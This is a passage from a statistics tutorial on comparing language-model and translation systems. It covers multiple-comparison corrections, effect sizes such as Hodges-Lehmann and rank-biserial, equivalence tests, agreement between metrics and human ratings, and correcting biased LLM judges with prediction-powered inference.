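In *evalci*, a paper on another Python package for evaluations, Chandrahas (2026) applied Holm's procedure to a published ranking of nine language models, which form 36 pairs. The ranking was based on MMLU, a test with 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, all with an adjusted p-value of 0.065. Without the adjustment, each would have been significant, since the published accuracies imply p-values of roughly 0.02 to 0.03. Chandrahas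 had no results for individual questions and had to use unpaired tests, so a paired analysis might well separate some of these models.

Unlike Holm's correction, Shaffer's procedure uses the logical links between comparisons. If three systems are not all equal on average, at most one pair can be equal. Once the developer has found one difference, the next threshold is therefore 0.05 instead of Holm's 0.025. This logic holds for averages but can fail for wins, because A can usually beat B, B usually beat C, and C usually beat A. It can also fail for the Wilcoxon test's null hypothesis, because the sum of two symmetric differences need not be symmetric.

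The Romano-Wolf procedure uses the correlation between comparisons. It resamples prompts, keeping all systems' scores on each prompt together, records the largest test statistic across comparisons each time, and sets the threshold from those maxima. It then removes the significant comparisons and repeats the process with the rest.

Arawjo simulated comparisons of 3 to 20 systems. In the table, "any false positive" is the percentage of simulations with no real differences between systems that still produced at least one significant result. "Best found" is the percentage of simulations in which the truly best system differed significantly from every other system.

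| Correction | Continuous: any false positive | Continuous: best found | Pass/fail: any false positive | Pass/fail: best found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 3.1 | 39.3 | 2.3 | 21.0 |
| Holm | 3.1 | 40.5 | 2.3 | 21.9 |
| Shaffer | 3.1 | 41.6 | 2.3 | 22.8 |
| Romano-Wolf | 4.0 | 41.5 | 3.5 | 22.8 |

Arawjo recommends Romano-Wolf for 30 or more prompts and Shaffer for fewer. But Romano-Wolf was no better than Shaffer at finding the best system, and it is less robust. On real pass/fail data with ten prompts, it produced a false positive 7.8% of the time. Arawjo also advises against Romano-Wolf if any system has fewer than five passes or five failures. The four corrections differ in power by at most about two percentage points, so Holm's procedure, which is simple and needs no special assumptions, is a reasonable default.

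Making fewer comparisons helps more than using a more sophisticated correction for multiple testing. Ten systems form 45 pairs, but a developer who only wants to know whether a new system beats the other nine needs just nine tests. Williams recommends comparing systems with one reference system in this way.

Testing on several metrics causes the same problem. In another experiment, Riezler and Maxwell changed how their system chose among candidate translations. The NIST score improved with p < 0.0001, while BLEU and an F-score fell slightly, though not significantly. Reporting only NIST would have been misleading. A developer who wants to claim an improvement on at least one metric has to correct for multiple tests or name one main metric beforehand. Claiming an improvement on every metric requires no correction, because each test has to be significant at the 0.05 level on its own.

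### From claim to test

| Claim | Scores | Test | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has the higher average | ROUGE, BERTScore, ratings | paired t-test or sign-flip test on the mean | rare failures may be missing from small test sets |
| A has the higher pass rate | pass/fail | exact or mid-p McNemar test | only disagreements count towards n |
| A wins on more prompts | any paired scores | sign test | ignores how large the wins are |
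| A typically scores higher | roughly symmetric differences | Wilcoxon signed-rank test | misleading for averages if D is skewed |
| A has the higher corpus score | BLEU, F-score | paired bootstrap or permutation test that recomputes the score | resample whole documents if sentences are related |
| A and B are interchangeable | any paired scores | sign-flip or Wilcoxon test | may miss differences that leave the centre of D unchanged |
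| A leads by enough to matter | any, with a minimum difference set beforehand | Bayesian analysis with a region of practical equivalence | depends on the chosen range and model |
| Several such claims at once | any | the matching test, then Holm's procedure | count every comparison made |

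## How large is the improvement?

A p-value depends on the number of prompts as well as the size of the difference, so a tiny improvement can be highly significant. Suppose the paired differences are normally distributed and A's average lead is 0.05 standard deviations, which means A beats B on only 52% of prompts. With 100 prompts, the Wilcoxon test typically gives a z-score of about 0.5, which is far from significant. With 10,000 prompts, z is typically about 4.9 and the p-value is near one in a million.

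Benavoli and colleagues measured how often a significant difference in accuracy is also larger than 1 percentage point. They compared five classifiers with each other on 54 datasets, and a t-test found 199 significant differences in 540 comparisons. In 142 of the 199 cases, the true difference was larger than 1 percentage point with at least 95% probability. In six it was smaller with at least 95% probability, and in the other 51 neither conclusion reached that probability.

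### What to report beside the p-value

An effect size measures how large a difference is. The simplest is the mean difference. In the earlier example with eight articles, the differences were +4, -1, +6, +3, -2, +8, +5 and +7 ROUGE points. Their mean is 3.75, and the 95% interval from the t-test runs from 0.7 to 6.8.

The Hodges-Lehmann estimate, which dates from 1963, is the natural companion to the Wilcoxon test because it estimates the pseudomedian. It is the median of the Walsh averages, the averages of all pairs of differences:

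$$\mathrm{HL} = \operatorname{median}\left\{\frac{D_i + D_j}{2} : i \le j\right\}.$$

The eight differences have 36 Walsh averages. Sorted from lowest to highest, the 18th and 19th are both 4, so the estimate is 4.0 points. The R package rankdifferencetest uses this definition. Zhu and colleagues' formula leaves out the average of each difference with itself. This lowers the estimate to 3.75 here but has little effect in a large test set.

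The sorted Walsh averages also give a confidence interval. The developer can test a lead of θ points by subtracting θ from every difference and rerunning the Wilcoxon test. The interval contains every θ that the test does not reject. With eight articles, the test rejects at the 0.05 level when the smaller rank sum is 3 or less, so the interval leaves out the three lowest and three highest Walsh averages and runs from 0.5 to 7.0. Its exact confidence level is 1 - 10/256, or about 96%. This method assumes that D is symmetric about its centre. The bootstrap interval used in rankdifferencetest does not need this assumption.

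The matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation is the difference between the two rank sums, as a share of their total:

$$r_{rb} = \frac{W^+ - W^-}{W^+ + W^-} = \frac{33 - 3}{36} = 0.83.$$

The matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation is 1 if A wins on every prompt, -1 if B does, and 0 if the rank sums are equal. In the example with 10,000 prompts, it is about 0.06.

Papers often report a different number, r = z/√n, under a similar name. For the eight articles, r is 2.10/√8, or 0.74. In large test sets without zeros or ties, r is about 0.87 times the rank-biserial correlation, so it cannot reach 1 even if A wins every time. Fiel Peres lists conventional labels for both measures in *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests*. An r of 0.3 is "medium" and 0.5 is "large", while a rank-biserial correlation is "large" at 0.43. A rank-biserial correlation of 0.5 is therefore "large", but the corresponding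 r of about 0.43 is only "medium".

*On Sequence-to-Sequence Models for Automated Log Parsing* (2026) shows why significance tests need an effect size alongside them. All its Wilcoxon tests of how input length affects a model's errors were significant, but every |r| was below 0.1, which the paper calls negligible. Since z = r√n, an r that small can be significant only with at least 385 pairs. However, r measures how consistently one condition comes out ahead, so a small r does not prove that the average difference is too small to matter.

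Finally, the developer should report the numbers of wins, ties and losses, which are six, zero and two here. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) does this well, giving the mean difference in rating and the wins, ties and losses over 585 questions with the test result for each pair of question-answering setups.

### What each measure leaves out

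The table applies the four measures to examples from earlier sections. The Hodges-Lehmann estimates include the zeros, and the rank-biserial correlations exclude them, as is common.

| Data | Mean | Hodges-Lehmann | Rank-biserial | Wins / ties / losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight articles | 3.75 | 4.0 | 0.83 | 6 / 0 / 2 |
| The same, but B botches article 6 (D = +40) | 7.75 | 4.5 | 0.83 | 6 / 0 / 2 |
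| 80 wins by 1 point, 20 losses by 9 | -1.0 | 1.0 | 0.28 | 80 / 0 / 20 |
| Rubric grades, 20 articles | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 7 / 12 / 1 |
| Rubric grades, 2,000 articles | 0.0035 | 0 | 0.78 | 7 / 1,992 / 1 |

In the second row, one botched summary doubles the mean but barely changes the Hodges-Lehmann estimate. That stability is useful if the failure was a fluke, such as a network error. It is a problem in the third row, where A's failures put B ahead by a full point on average but every measure except the mean favours A. The mean alone doesn't show that A has occasional large failures, since an average of -1 could also come from A being slightly worse on every article. When failures matter, the developer can also report a count of them, such as the number of articles on which each system trails by more than 5 points.

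The last two rows have the same rank-biserial correlation because it ignores the zeros. Pratt's treatment of zeros still gives nearly equal values, 0.76 and 0.75. Dividing by the sum of all the ranks, including those of the zeros, would give 0.48 for the 20 articles and 0.006 for the 2,000. The help page for rcompanion's R function *wilcoxonPairedRC* lists several ways to treat zeros, so a paper should state which one it used.

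The rank-biserial correlation also stops growing once one system wins every time. *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models* (2026) compared ways of prompting a model to translate Spanish journalism into Chinese. One prompt raised the mean score by 0.81 over the baseline and another by 0.48, but both had a correlation of 1.00 because they won on all 12 pairs. The p-value of 0.0005 was the same too. (The 12 pairs seem to come from only four articles, each with prompts in three languages, so they are probably not independent and the p-value is too low.)

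### Testing whether a difference is negligible

The developer cannot tell from these numbers alone whether an improvement is worth having. To decide, the developer needs a smallest worthwhile difference, δ, which should be chosen before seeing the results.

An equivalence test can then show that the true difference is smaller than δ, which a non-significant result from an ordinary test cannot do. The retrieval study describes two models as tied because p = 0.83. With 585 questions, the models may well be practically equal, but a confidence interval is needed to show this.

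Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the standard method, two one-sided tests, which researchers first used to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. For paired differences, the two test statistics are

$$t_L = \frac{\bar{D} + \delta}{s_D/\sqrt{n}}, \qquad t_U = \frac{\bar{D} - \delta}{s_D/\sqrt{n}}.$$

The first test's null hypothesis is that A is worse by δ or more, and the second's is that A is better by δ or more. If the developer rejects both at the 0.05 level, the systems are equivalent for practical purposes. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the mean difference lies between -δ and δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test puts its whole 5% on one side. The two tests need no correction for multiple comparisons, since both must reject their null hypotheses.

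Suppose δ is 1 ROUGE point and the standard deviation of D is 5 points:

| Articles | Mean lead | p-value (t-test) | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.0000006 | 0.17 to 0.33 | A is better, but negligibly |
| 200 | 0.1 | 0.78 | -0.48 to 0.68 | any difference is negligible |
| 200 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.42 to 1.58 | A is better, perhaps not by enough |
| 200 | 2 | 0.00000005 | 1.42 to 2.58 | A is better by enough to matter |
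| 20 | 1 | 0.38 | -0.93 to 2.93 | inconclusive |

The first row is the example from the start of this section, in ROUGE points. Its t statistics are 25 and -15, so the data rule out a worthwhile difference in either direction, even though the difference from zero is highly significant. In the last row, t_U is exactly 0 and its p-value is 0.5. The 20 articles are not enough to show either that A is better or that the systems are equivalent.

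The same procedure works with the Wilcoxon test. The developer adds δ to every difference for one test and subtracts it for the other, or checks whether the 90% Hodges-Lehmann interval lies between -δ and δ. The conclusion is about the pseudomedian and, like the estimate, can miss rare failures.

In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) found a difference that was statistically significant but negligible by their own standard. Professional translators scored Korean translations out of 100 in three conditions: isolated segments, coherent documents, and documents patched together from several systems' translations. Isolated segments scored 1.09 points lower than segments in the patched documents. The 90% interval, 0.52 to 1.65 points, excludes zero but lies well within the 3-point margin they had set in advance.

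That margin looks generous. Among the isolated segments, the five highest-rated sources (four systems and a human translator) scored within 2.7 points of each other, but the study's tests divided them into two groups. A gap that counts as negligible between conditions is therefore large enough to affect the ranking of systems. Equivalent scores also do not guarantee equivalent text. Coherent and patched documents had equivalent scores, but readers who saw both versions of a passage picked the coherent one as a single translator's work 87% of the time.

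Equivalence tests need large samples. If the true mean difference is zero, the number of prompts required is about

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_{\beta/2})^2\, s_D^2}{\delta^2},$$

where the two z-values are 1.645 and 1.28 for 80% power. With a standard deviation of 5 points, a threshold of 1 point takes about 214 articles and a threshold of half a point takes about 856. For pass/fail scores, the variance is roughly the share of prompts on which only one system passes. If this share is 18%, as in the earlier factual-error example, showing that the pass rates are within 2 percentage points takes about 3,850 articles.

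*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives a similar formula for comparing a model with a compressed copy, but uses 0.84 in place of 1.28. Here that would give about 2,780 articles and an actual power of about 60% instead of 80%. The value 0.84 is too small because it allows for the interval crossing only one of the equivalence bounds by chance, when the interval could cross either.

### The Bayesian signed-rank test

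Benavoli and colleagues recommend a Bayesian version of the signed-rank test with a region of practical equivalence from -r to r. It works as follows:

1. Add one imaginary difference of zero to the data. This is the prior, and it counts half as much as a real observation.
2. Give all the differences random weights that add up to 1. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which treats the real differences alike on average.
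3. Using these weights, find the share of Walsh averages below -r, the share between -r and r, and the share above r.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times (they used 150,000 repetitions), and count how often each of the three shares is the largest.

The three frequencies are the posterior probabilities that B is practically better, that the systems are practically equivalent, and that A is practically better. In their main example, each difference is the gap between two classifiers' accuracy on one of the 54 datasets, and r is 1 percentage point:

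| First and second classifier | Wilcoxon p | First better | Equivalent | Second better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, AODE | 0.000001 | 0.000 | 0.103 | 0.897 |
| J48, J48 grafted | below 0.001 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| AODE, hidden naive Bayes | 0.654 | 0.001 | 0.956 | 0.042 |
| Naive Bayes, J48 | 0.463 | 0.228 | 0.004 | 0.768 |

The two J48 programs, which are variants of one decision-tree method, differ by a statistically significant but negligible amount. The last two rows both have high p-values but support different conclusions. AODE and hidden naive Bayes have a 96% probability of being practically equivalent. Naive Bayes and J48 are almost certainly not practically equivalent, but the data don't show clearly which is better. Moving the imaginary observation to plus or minus infinity changed these probabilities by less than 0.04.

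The Bayesian test can be misleading when applied to individual prompts. Its region of practical equivalence applies to the average of two differences, not to the mean over all prompts, and differences on single prompts vary much more than differences between whole datasets. In the example with 10,000 articles and a mean lead of 0.25 points, about 42% of Walsh averages are above 1 point, 36% are below -1, and 22% are in between. The Bayesian test would therefore give a probability close to 1 that A is practically better, even though the equivalence test shows that the mean lead is negligible.

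Benavoli and colleagues count it as an advantage that their test does not assume symmetry, but the test still does not compare averages. If A wins on 80 examples by 1 point and loses on 20 by 9, and the region of practical equivalence is half a point, the test gives a probability of about 98% that A is practically better, although B's average is 1 point higher. The equivalence test, or a Bayesian analysis of the mean such as the one Williams recommends, is a better choice for a developer who cares about the mean.

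### Choosing the threshold

In medicine, the threshold for an important difference can come from patients. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example for lower back pain, which patients rate on a 100-millimetre line. The smallest important difference is 9 millimetres, the point at which patients start to say they feel "slightly better" instead of "equal". A developer could similarly show readers pairs of summaries and find the score gap at which they start to call one slightly better. This only works if readers tend to prefer the summaries with better scores.

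Costs can also set a threshold. If A costs 2 cents more per summary than B and an editor's time costs 50 cents a minute, A must save more than 2.4 seconds of editing per summary to be worth buying. The best test would use paired differences in measured editing time, since nobody knows how many seconds of editing a ROUGE point saves.

If the main concern is factual errors and each one costs $20 to correct, the extra 2 cents pay for themselves once A reduces the error rate by 0.1 percentage points. That threshold is easy to justify, but it is nearly impossible to test because, if the systems disagree on 18% of articles, showing that they are equivalent to within 0.1 points would take about 1.5 million articles.

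Without such reasons, researchers rely on conventions. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) treats differences of less than 5 percentage points between eight similar models as negligible, because the gap between them and a better group is 30 to 48 points. Five points is small relative to that gap, but a user choosing among the eight might still care about it. The study sensibly repeats its tests with thresholds of 3 and 7 points.

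Another convention sets the threshold as a fraction of the standard deviation. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) mentions a rule of half a standard deviation, which would have been 0.44 points on its five-point scale. The paper uses a stricter threshold of 0.25 points, and the 90% interval for the difference between two models, 0.002 to 0.229, falls just within that threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, the same ratings would have been inconclusive.

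Lakens points out that the same standardised threshold can correspond to different raw differences in different studies. This can happen even within one evaluation. In the earlier pass/fail example, averaging ten answers per question instead of using one reduced the standard deviation of D from 0.65 to 0.34. Williams's default threshold, a tenth of a standard deviation, would fall from 6.5 percentage points to 3.4. A true lead of 5 points would then change from negligible to worthwhile, although neither system had changed.

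When there is no better basis for a threshold, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect the researcher has the resources to detect. This makes the limits of a small study visible, but it bases the threshold on those resources rather than on readers' needs. He also notes that such a threshold cannot show that an effect is too small to matter to anyone. A newsroom and a hospital could reasonably choose different thresholds for the same summariser.

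A developer can let readers apply their own threshold by reporting the smallest δ for which the equivalence test would succeed. This is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% interval. Kaplan reports it for changes in a model's behaviour, as does *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which warns that a bound calculated from the data only rules out larger effects and does not establish equivalence. In the table above, the bound is 0.33 points with 10,000 articles and 2.93 with 20. A reader whose threshold is half a point can treat the systems as equivalent in the first case but needs more data in the second.

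## Do higher scores mean better text?

A threshold in ROUGE points or rubric grades is useful only if higher scores go with better summaries, and a significance test on the scores cannot reveal whether they do. The paired difference has two parts:

$$D = Q + M.$$

Q is the difference between the two summaries in the quality that readers care about, and M is the difference between the scorer's errors on them. The test uses the sum of Q and M.

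Suppose A and B write equally good summaries, but A's are longer, and an LLM judge gives longer summaries slightly higher grades. This gives A an average lead of 0.2 points. If the standard deviation of D is 1 point, 100 articles typically give a z-score of 2, 400 give 4 and 1,600 give 8. The confidence interval also narrows around 0.2, even though the true difference in quality is zero. A second test on new articles would repeat the error, because the judge would favour length there as well.

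In *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) compared three pairs of real translation systems on test sets of increasing size. As the test sets grew, the average gap between the two systems' scores hardly changed, but the p-value fell steadily.

### How large a gain do people agree with?

Translation has the best data on this question because WMT, a yearly conference on machine translation, collects human ratings alongside automatic scores. In early results, the correlation between the two was often above 0.9. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found that a few very bad systems were responsible for much of this agreement. Across 22 English-German systems, BLEU had a correlation of 0.97 with human ratings, and a metric called YiSi-2 had 0.92. Without the two outlying systems, the correlations fell to 0.81 and -0.01. YiSi-2 was therefore little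 help in choosing between working systems, which is the choice developers usually face.

Kocmi and colleagues looked at pairs of systems instead. They had human ratings for 6,530 pairs, covering 94 languages. For each size of gain in a metric, they took the 300 pairs with the closest gains and counted how often people's average rating favoured the same system as the metric. They then fitted a smooth curve to the results. The table gives the gain, in points, at which people and the metric agree on a given share of pairs:

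| Metric | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.78 | 1.39 | 2.34 | never |
| chrF | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.63 | 3.05 |
| COMET-22 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

BLEU counts words that match a reference translation, and chrF counts matching characters. COMET and CometKiwi are neural networks that predict human ratings, and CometKiwi does so without a reference. A gain of 1 point means much more in COMET than in BLEU. When one system scores 1.06 BLEU points higher than another, people still favour the lower-scoring system about one time in three, even if the difference is highly statistically significant.

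Agreement of 80% means that human ratings favored the higher-scoring system in 80% of the pairs of systems compared, not that 80% of readers prefer that system. Some of the disagreement at small gains comes from the human ratings, which are noisy when two systems are close.

The thresholds depend heavily on which systems are compared. A gain of 2 BLEU points matched human ratings about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time when the systems were unrelated. Agreement has also fallen over time. BLEU matched human ratings on 74% of the pairs from 2019 to 2021 and 61% of those from 2022 and 2023, while CometKiwi fell from 84% to 75%. Kocmi and colleagues suggest this is because newer systems are closer in quality and newer test sets cover more kinds of text. Almost none of the systems they studied were large language models, so the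 table may not hold for current systems.

### When the metric and the readers disagree

For WMT's 2025 comparison, the organisers first combined several metrics into one automatic ranking. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warned that this ranking might favour systems that use metrics to choose among candidate translations. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in it for all but one language pair. In the human ratings, later reported in Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, the system was level with the best for Korean and Italian but between 8th and 12th for Japanese. Its developers had used two metrics as the training signal, and the automatic ranking included metrics closely related to both.

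The largest gap was in translation from English into Egyptian Arabic. People gave 3.2 points out of 100 to Shy-hunyuan-MT and 77.0 to GPT-4.1, although GPT-4.1 had scored well below it on the metrics. Systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect. Metrics that compare a translation only with its source can easily miss this mistake because their input usually doesn't specify the intended language or dialect.

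In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers preferred human translations of fiction, but every automatic metric scored the machine translations higher. CometKiwi gave the machine translations an average of 0.760 and the human ones 0.722. This gap is 3.8 points on the scale of the table above, where 1.2 points corresponds to 95% agreement with people. Every metric's correlation with readers' judgments of individual passages was slightly to moderately negative. A threshold based on one kind of text can therefore fail completely on another.

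Small human studies are less conclusive. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) compared a translation model before and after further training, using about 50 sentences per language. For Traditional Chinese, the new version scored 3.94 points higher on chrF++, a variant of chrF, and people clearly preferred it. For Bengali, it scored 1.98 points higher, but people slightly preferred the old version. For Turkish, each version won 42% of the sentences, which the paper interprets as a sign that the training did no harm. But people had a preference on only about 40 of the Turkish sentences. With that few, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if one version's true win rate on such sentences were at least about 70%.

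How well a metric agrees with people can depend on the direction of translation. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), BLEU agreed with people moderately well on translations from Esperanto into Spanish, but hardly better than chance on translations from Spanish into Esperanto. Agreement can also depend on how the text is presented. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, the rank correlation between human ratings of nine systems and word- or character-matching metrics was 0.67 for coherent documents and 0.89 for patched-together ones. However, nine systems form only 36 pairs, and the metrics and human ratings ordered six of them differently for the coherent documents and two for the patched-together ones.

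There seems to be no comparable table of thresholds for ROUGE or for news summaries. The developer would have to collect human ratings to find out how much the score must rise before readers agree that the summaries are better.

### Why a judge can agree with people and still mislead

An LLM judge is more flexible than ROUGE, but it tends to give higher grades to longer answers, confident answers and answers from its own model. A significant difference in a judge's grades may reflect these biases rather than better text.

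*StatABench* (2026), a benchmark for statistical analysis, nevertheless uses a Wilcoxon test as evidence that its judge is reliable. The judge graded two models of clearly different ability on seven qualities, averaged over three tasks, and the stronger model scored higher on all seven. The p-value was 0.016, the lowest possible with seven pairs. But the seven pairs of scores come from the same answers, so they are not independent. The result also shows only that the judge consistently scored one model higher. It was the expected model, but a judge that consistently favoured one of the two, chosen at random, would have favoured the stronger one half the time.

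Researchers more often check a judge by comparing its grades with human grades on a sample of outputs. Arawjo simulated this practice with biased judges and found that a judge can agree closely with people and still carry a high risk of false positives. With ratings from 1 to 5, the risk was highest when agreement was about 0.80 to 0.90 on two common measures, quadratic-weighted kappa and the intraclass correlation, and it returned to the intended 5% only above 0.99. On continuous scores, the risk rose steadily with the correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores. For pass/fail grades, higher agreement reduced the risk, but in one set of simulations a kappa of 0.81 still came with a false positive rate of about 37%.

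The reason is that agreement depends mostly on the large differences between good and bad summaries, while the comparison depends on a small average difference between two systems. Suppose A and B are equally good, and human grades have a standard deviation of 1 point. The judge adds 0.15 points to A's grades, subtracts 0.15 from B's, and makes random errors as well. If the true grades of the two systems have a correlation of 0.5, a t-test on 200 articles behaves like this:

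| Standard deviation of the judge's random errors | Correlation with human grades | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 29% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 93% |
| 0 | 0.99 | 99% |

The bias is the same in every row, so it barely affects the correlation. Random errors lower the correlation but make the bias harder to detect, so a more consistent judge makes the false finding more likely. Whole-number ratings are probably an exception when the judge makes almost no random errors, because rounding to the nearest grade usually removes a bias of less than half a point.

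Arawjo also demonstrated the problem using 860 real essays on four topics by students learning English. Six language models graded the essays, and he averaged their grades. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the averaged grades agreed with those of trained raters at a kappa of 0.66, which researchers conventionally call "substantial". Tests on the models' grades found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), and three of the six pairs of topics differed significantly after Holm's correction. But the trained raters had graded all 860 essays, and their averages for the four topics ranged only from 3.06 to 3.15, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.47). The models had overrated one topic by 0.15 points and underrated another by 0.06. Because the essays were not paired, these tests were relatives of the rank-sum test, but the signed-rank test does not correct for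 such a bias either.

A biased judge can also hide a real improvement. In another of his examples, with simulated data, a new prompt shortened an AI tool's written feedback and improved its quality by 1.5 points out of 25. The judge gave higher scores to longer feedback, so it scored the new version 0.08 points lower than the old one.

### Correcting the judge with human grades

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many cheap judge grades with a few human ones. For two summarisers it works as follows:

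1. The judge grades both summaries of every article.
2. The developer draws some of the articles at random, and people grade both summaries of each.
3. On those articles, the developer compares the human differences with the judge's differences. The gap between their averages estimates the judge's bias.
4. The developer uses this gap to correct the judge's result on the remaining articles.

The corrected estimate of A's average lead is

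$$\hat{D} = \bar{H}_{\text{lab}} + \lambda\left(\bar{J}_{\text{rest}} - \bar{J}_{\text{lab}}\right).$$

Here $\bar{H}_{\text{lab}}$ is A's average lead in the human grades, $\bar{J}_{\text{lab}}$ is its average lead in the judge's grades of the same articles, and $\bar{J}_{\text{rest}}$ is its average lead in the judge's grades of all the other articles. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the judge's differences follow the human ones more closely. If people grade a random sample of the articles, the two judge averages are equal in expectation. Any bias the judge has towards A then raises both equally and cancels out, so the estimate is right on average for any fixed λ.

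Suppose there are 1,000 articles, and people grade 100 of them. On those 100, model A leads by 0.05 points in the human grades and by 0.35 in the judge's grades. On the other 900, A leads by 0.40 in the judge's grades. If the human and judge score differences each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.7, the best λ is 0.63, and the corrected lead is 0.05 + 0.63 × (0.40 − 0.35), or about 0.08.

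| Grades used | A's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 1,000 articles | 0.40 | 0.33 to 0.46 |
| People alone, 100 articles | 0.05 | -0.15 to 0.25 |
| Both, with the correction | 0.08 | -0.07 to 0.23 |

The judge's grades alone would give a highly significant lead that the human grades do not support. The corrected interval is about a quarter narrower than the one from human grades alone. It also includes the uncertainty in the judge's bias, which is estimated at 0.30 from 100 articles. Subtracting 0.30 from the judge's result would leave that uncertainty out.

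When Arawjo applied corrected tests to the essays, the difference between topics was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.31). He repeated the analysis with 300 random samples of human grades, and the corrected tests produced a false finding in 3.7% of them. The uncorrected tests would have produced one every time, because they use the same judge grades no matter which essays people grade.

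### The corrected Wilcoxon test

The correction works for averages because each article contributes its own term. Ranks are different, because the rank of one article's difference depends on all the others. A difference that ranks 60th among 100 hand-graded articles might rank 600th among 1,000. Arawjo therefore replaces the rank sum with the pairwise averages that it counts. His version of the test estimates

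$$\theta = P(D_1 + D_2 > 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(D_1 + D_2 = 0) - \tfrac{1}{2},$$

which is zero when the pseudomedian is zero. For the eight articles in the earlier example, 33 of the 36 pairwise averages were positive, so the estimate is 33/36 - 1/2, or 0.42. A developer can compute this number for any subset of articles, so the correction has the same form as before:

$$\hat{\theta} = \hat{\theta}^{H}_{\text{lab}} + \lambda\left(\hat{\theta}^{J}_{\text{rest}} - \hat{\theta}^{J}_{\text{lab}}\right).$$

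Suppose 54% of the pairwise averages are positive in the human grades, while 62% are positive in the judge's grades on the same articles and 65% on the rest. Subtracting 0.5 from each share gives 0.04, 0.12 and 0.15. With λ = 0.6, the estimate is 0.04 + 0.6 × (0.15 - 0.12), or about 0.06. To find the standard error, the program randomly flips the signs of the human differences 200 times, measures how much θ varies, and adds the uncertainty from the judge's grades and from λ. It then divides the estimate by its standard error and compares the result with Student's t distribution.

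In simulations with biased judges, the corrected test had an average false positive rate of 4.4%, compared with 15.6% for the ordinary Wilcoxon test on the judge's grades. With grades from real judges, the rates were 4.3% and 86%. Arawjo made the second comparison deliberately harsh by using a different judge for each of the two "systems", so the ordinary test mostly detected differences between judges.

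The correction accounts for the judge's errors but not for skewness, so the corrected t-test is still the better choice for a claim about averages. It also had more power in these simulations, 48% compared with 33% for the corrected Wilcoxon test. With the human grades alone, the t-test had 23% power and the Wilcoxon test had 15%.

For both tests, people must grade a random sample of articles, including both systems' summaries of each one. If they check only summaries that look suspicious, the judge's errors on those will not represent its errors elsewhere. With non-random samples, the corrected Wilcoxon test's false positive rate averaged 4.7% but reached 18% in the worst setting. Arawjo recommends grading at least 30 articles by hand and sets 15 as the minimum. The developer must not use these articles to improve the judge's prompt, because the judge's errors on them would then be unusually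 small.

How much the judge's grades help depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's differences and the human ones. With n hand-graded articles out of N, the corrected result is about as precise as one from

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2\left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)}$$

hand-graded articles. In the example with 1,000 articles, the 100 human grades are worth 179. Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using. Some real judges are far below that. In his data, the correlation between judges' and people's grades was 0.82 for app reviews but only about 0.25 for translations. At 0.25, 100 human grades would be worth just 106. These figures pool several fairly small models, so a stronger judge might do better.

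### Asking readers directly

The correction treats the human grades as the truth, so those grades have to measure the right thing. A newsroom might care about factual errors, or about how long an editor needs to fix a summary. The developer should first decide which quality to measure, then have people compare A's and B's summaries of a random sample of articles. The raters should work independently, see the summaries in random order without knowing which system wrote which, and be free to answer that there is no difference.

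Raters can still see a summary's length and style when the systems' names are hidden, and they can mistake a longer summary for a better one. Giving them a specific task, such as checking each claim against the article or editing the summary until it is fit to publish, reduces this risk. These tasks give better evidence of the summary's usefulness than an overall impression does.

The developer should also read the worst outputs, starting with the articles that have the largest score differences in either direction. The scorer may have missed some failures, as the metrics did with Egyptian Arabic, and a random sample can catch these. If a careful reader finds no serious failure in 200 randomly chosen summaries, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, since a system with that rate has a 5% chance of producing 200 good summaries in a row. At that rate, a newsroom that publishes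 1,000 summaries a week would have about 15 serious failures among them.

Human ratings are noisy too. In the WMT25 results of Kocmi and colleagues, the correlation between annotators ranged from 0.17 for Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic. Agreement was easy for Egyptian Arabic because the systems' average scores ranged from 1 to 79, so the high correlation doesn't necessarily mean that its annotators were more careful. For Chinese, where every system scored between 70 and 89, the correlation was 0.23.

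Raters also have biases. A researcher who re-examined the Serbian ratings found that some annotators had marked every word as an error because the translation was in the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic. The scores for such passages ranged from 10 to 90. Other annotators had missed nonexistent words. The researcher also marked passages with exceptionally natural phrasing, and the system with the most of these was in the middle of the official ranking, which was based on errors. Raters can prefer different systems depending on whether they look for mistakes or good writing.

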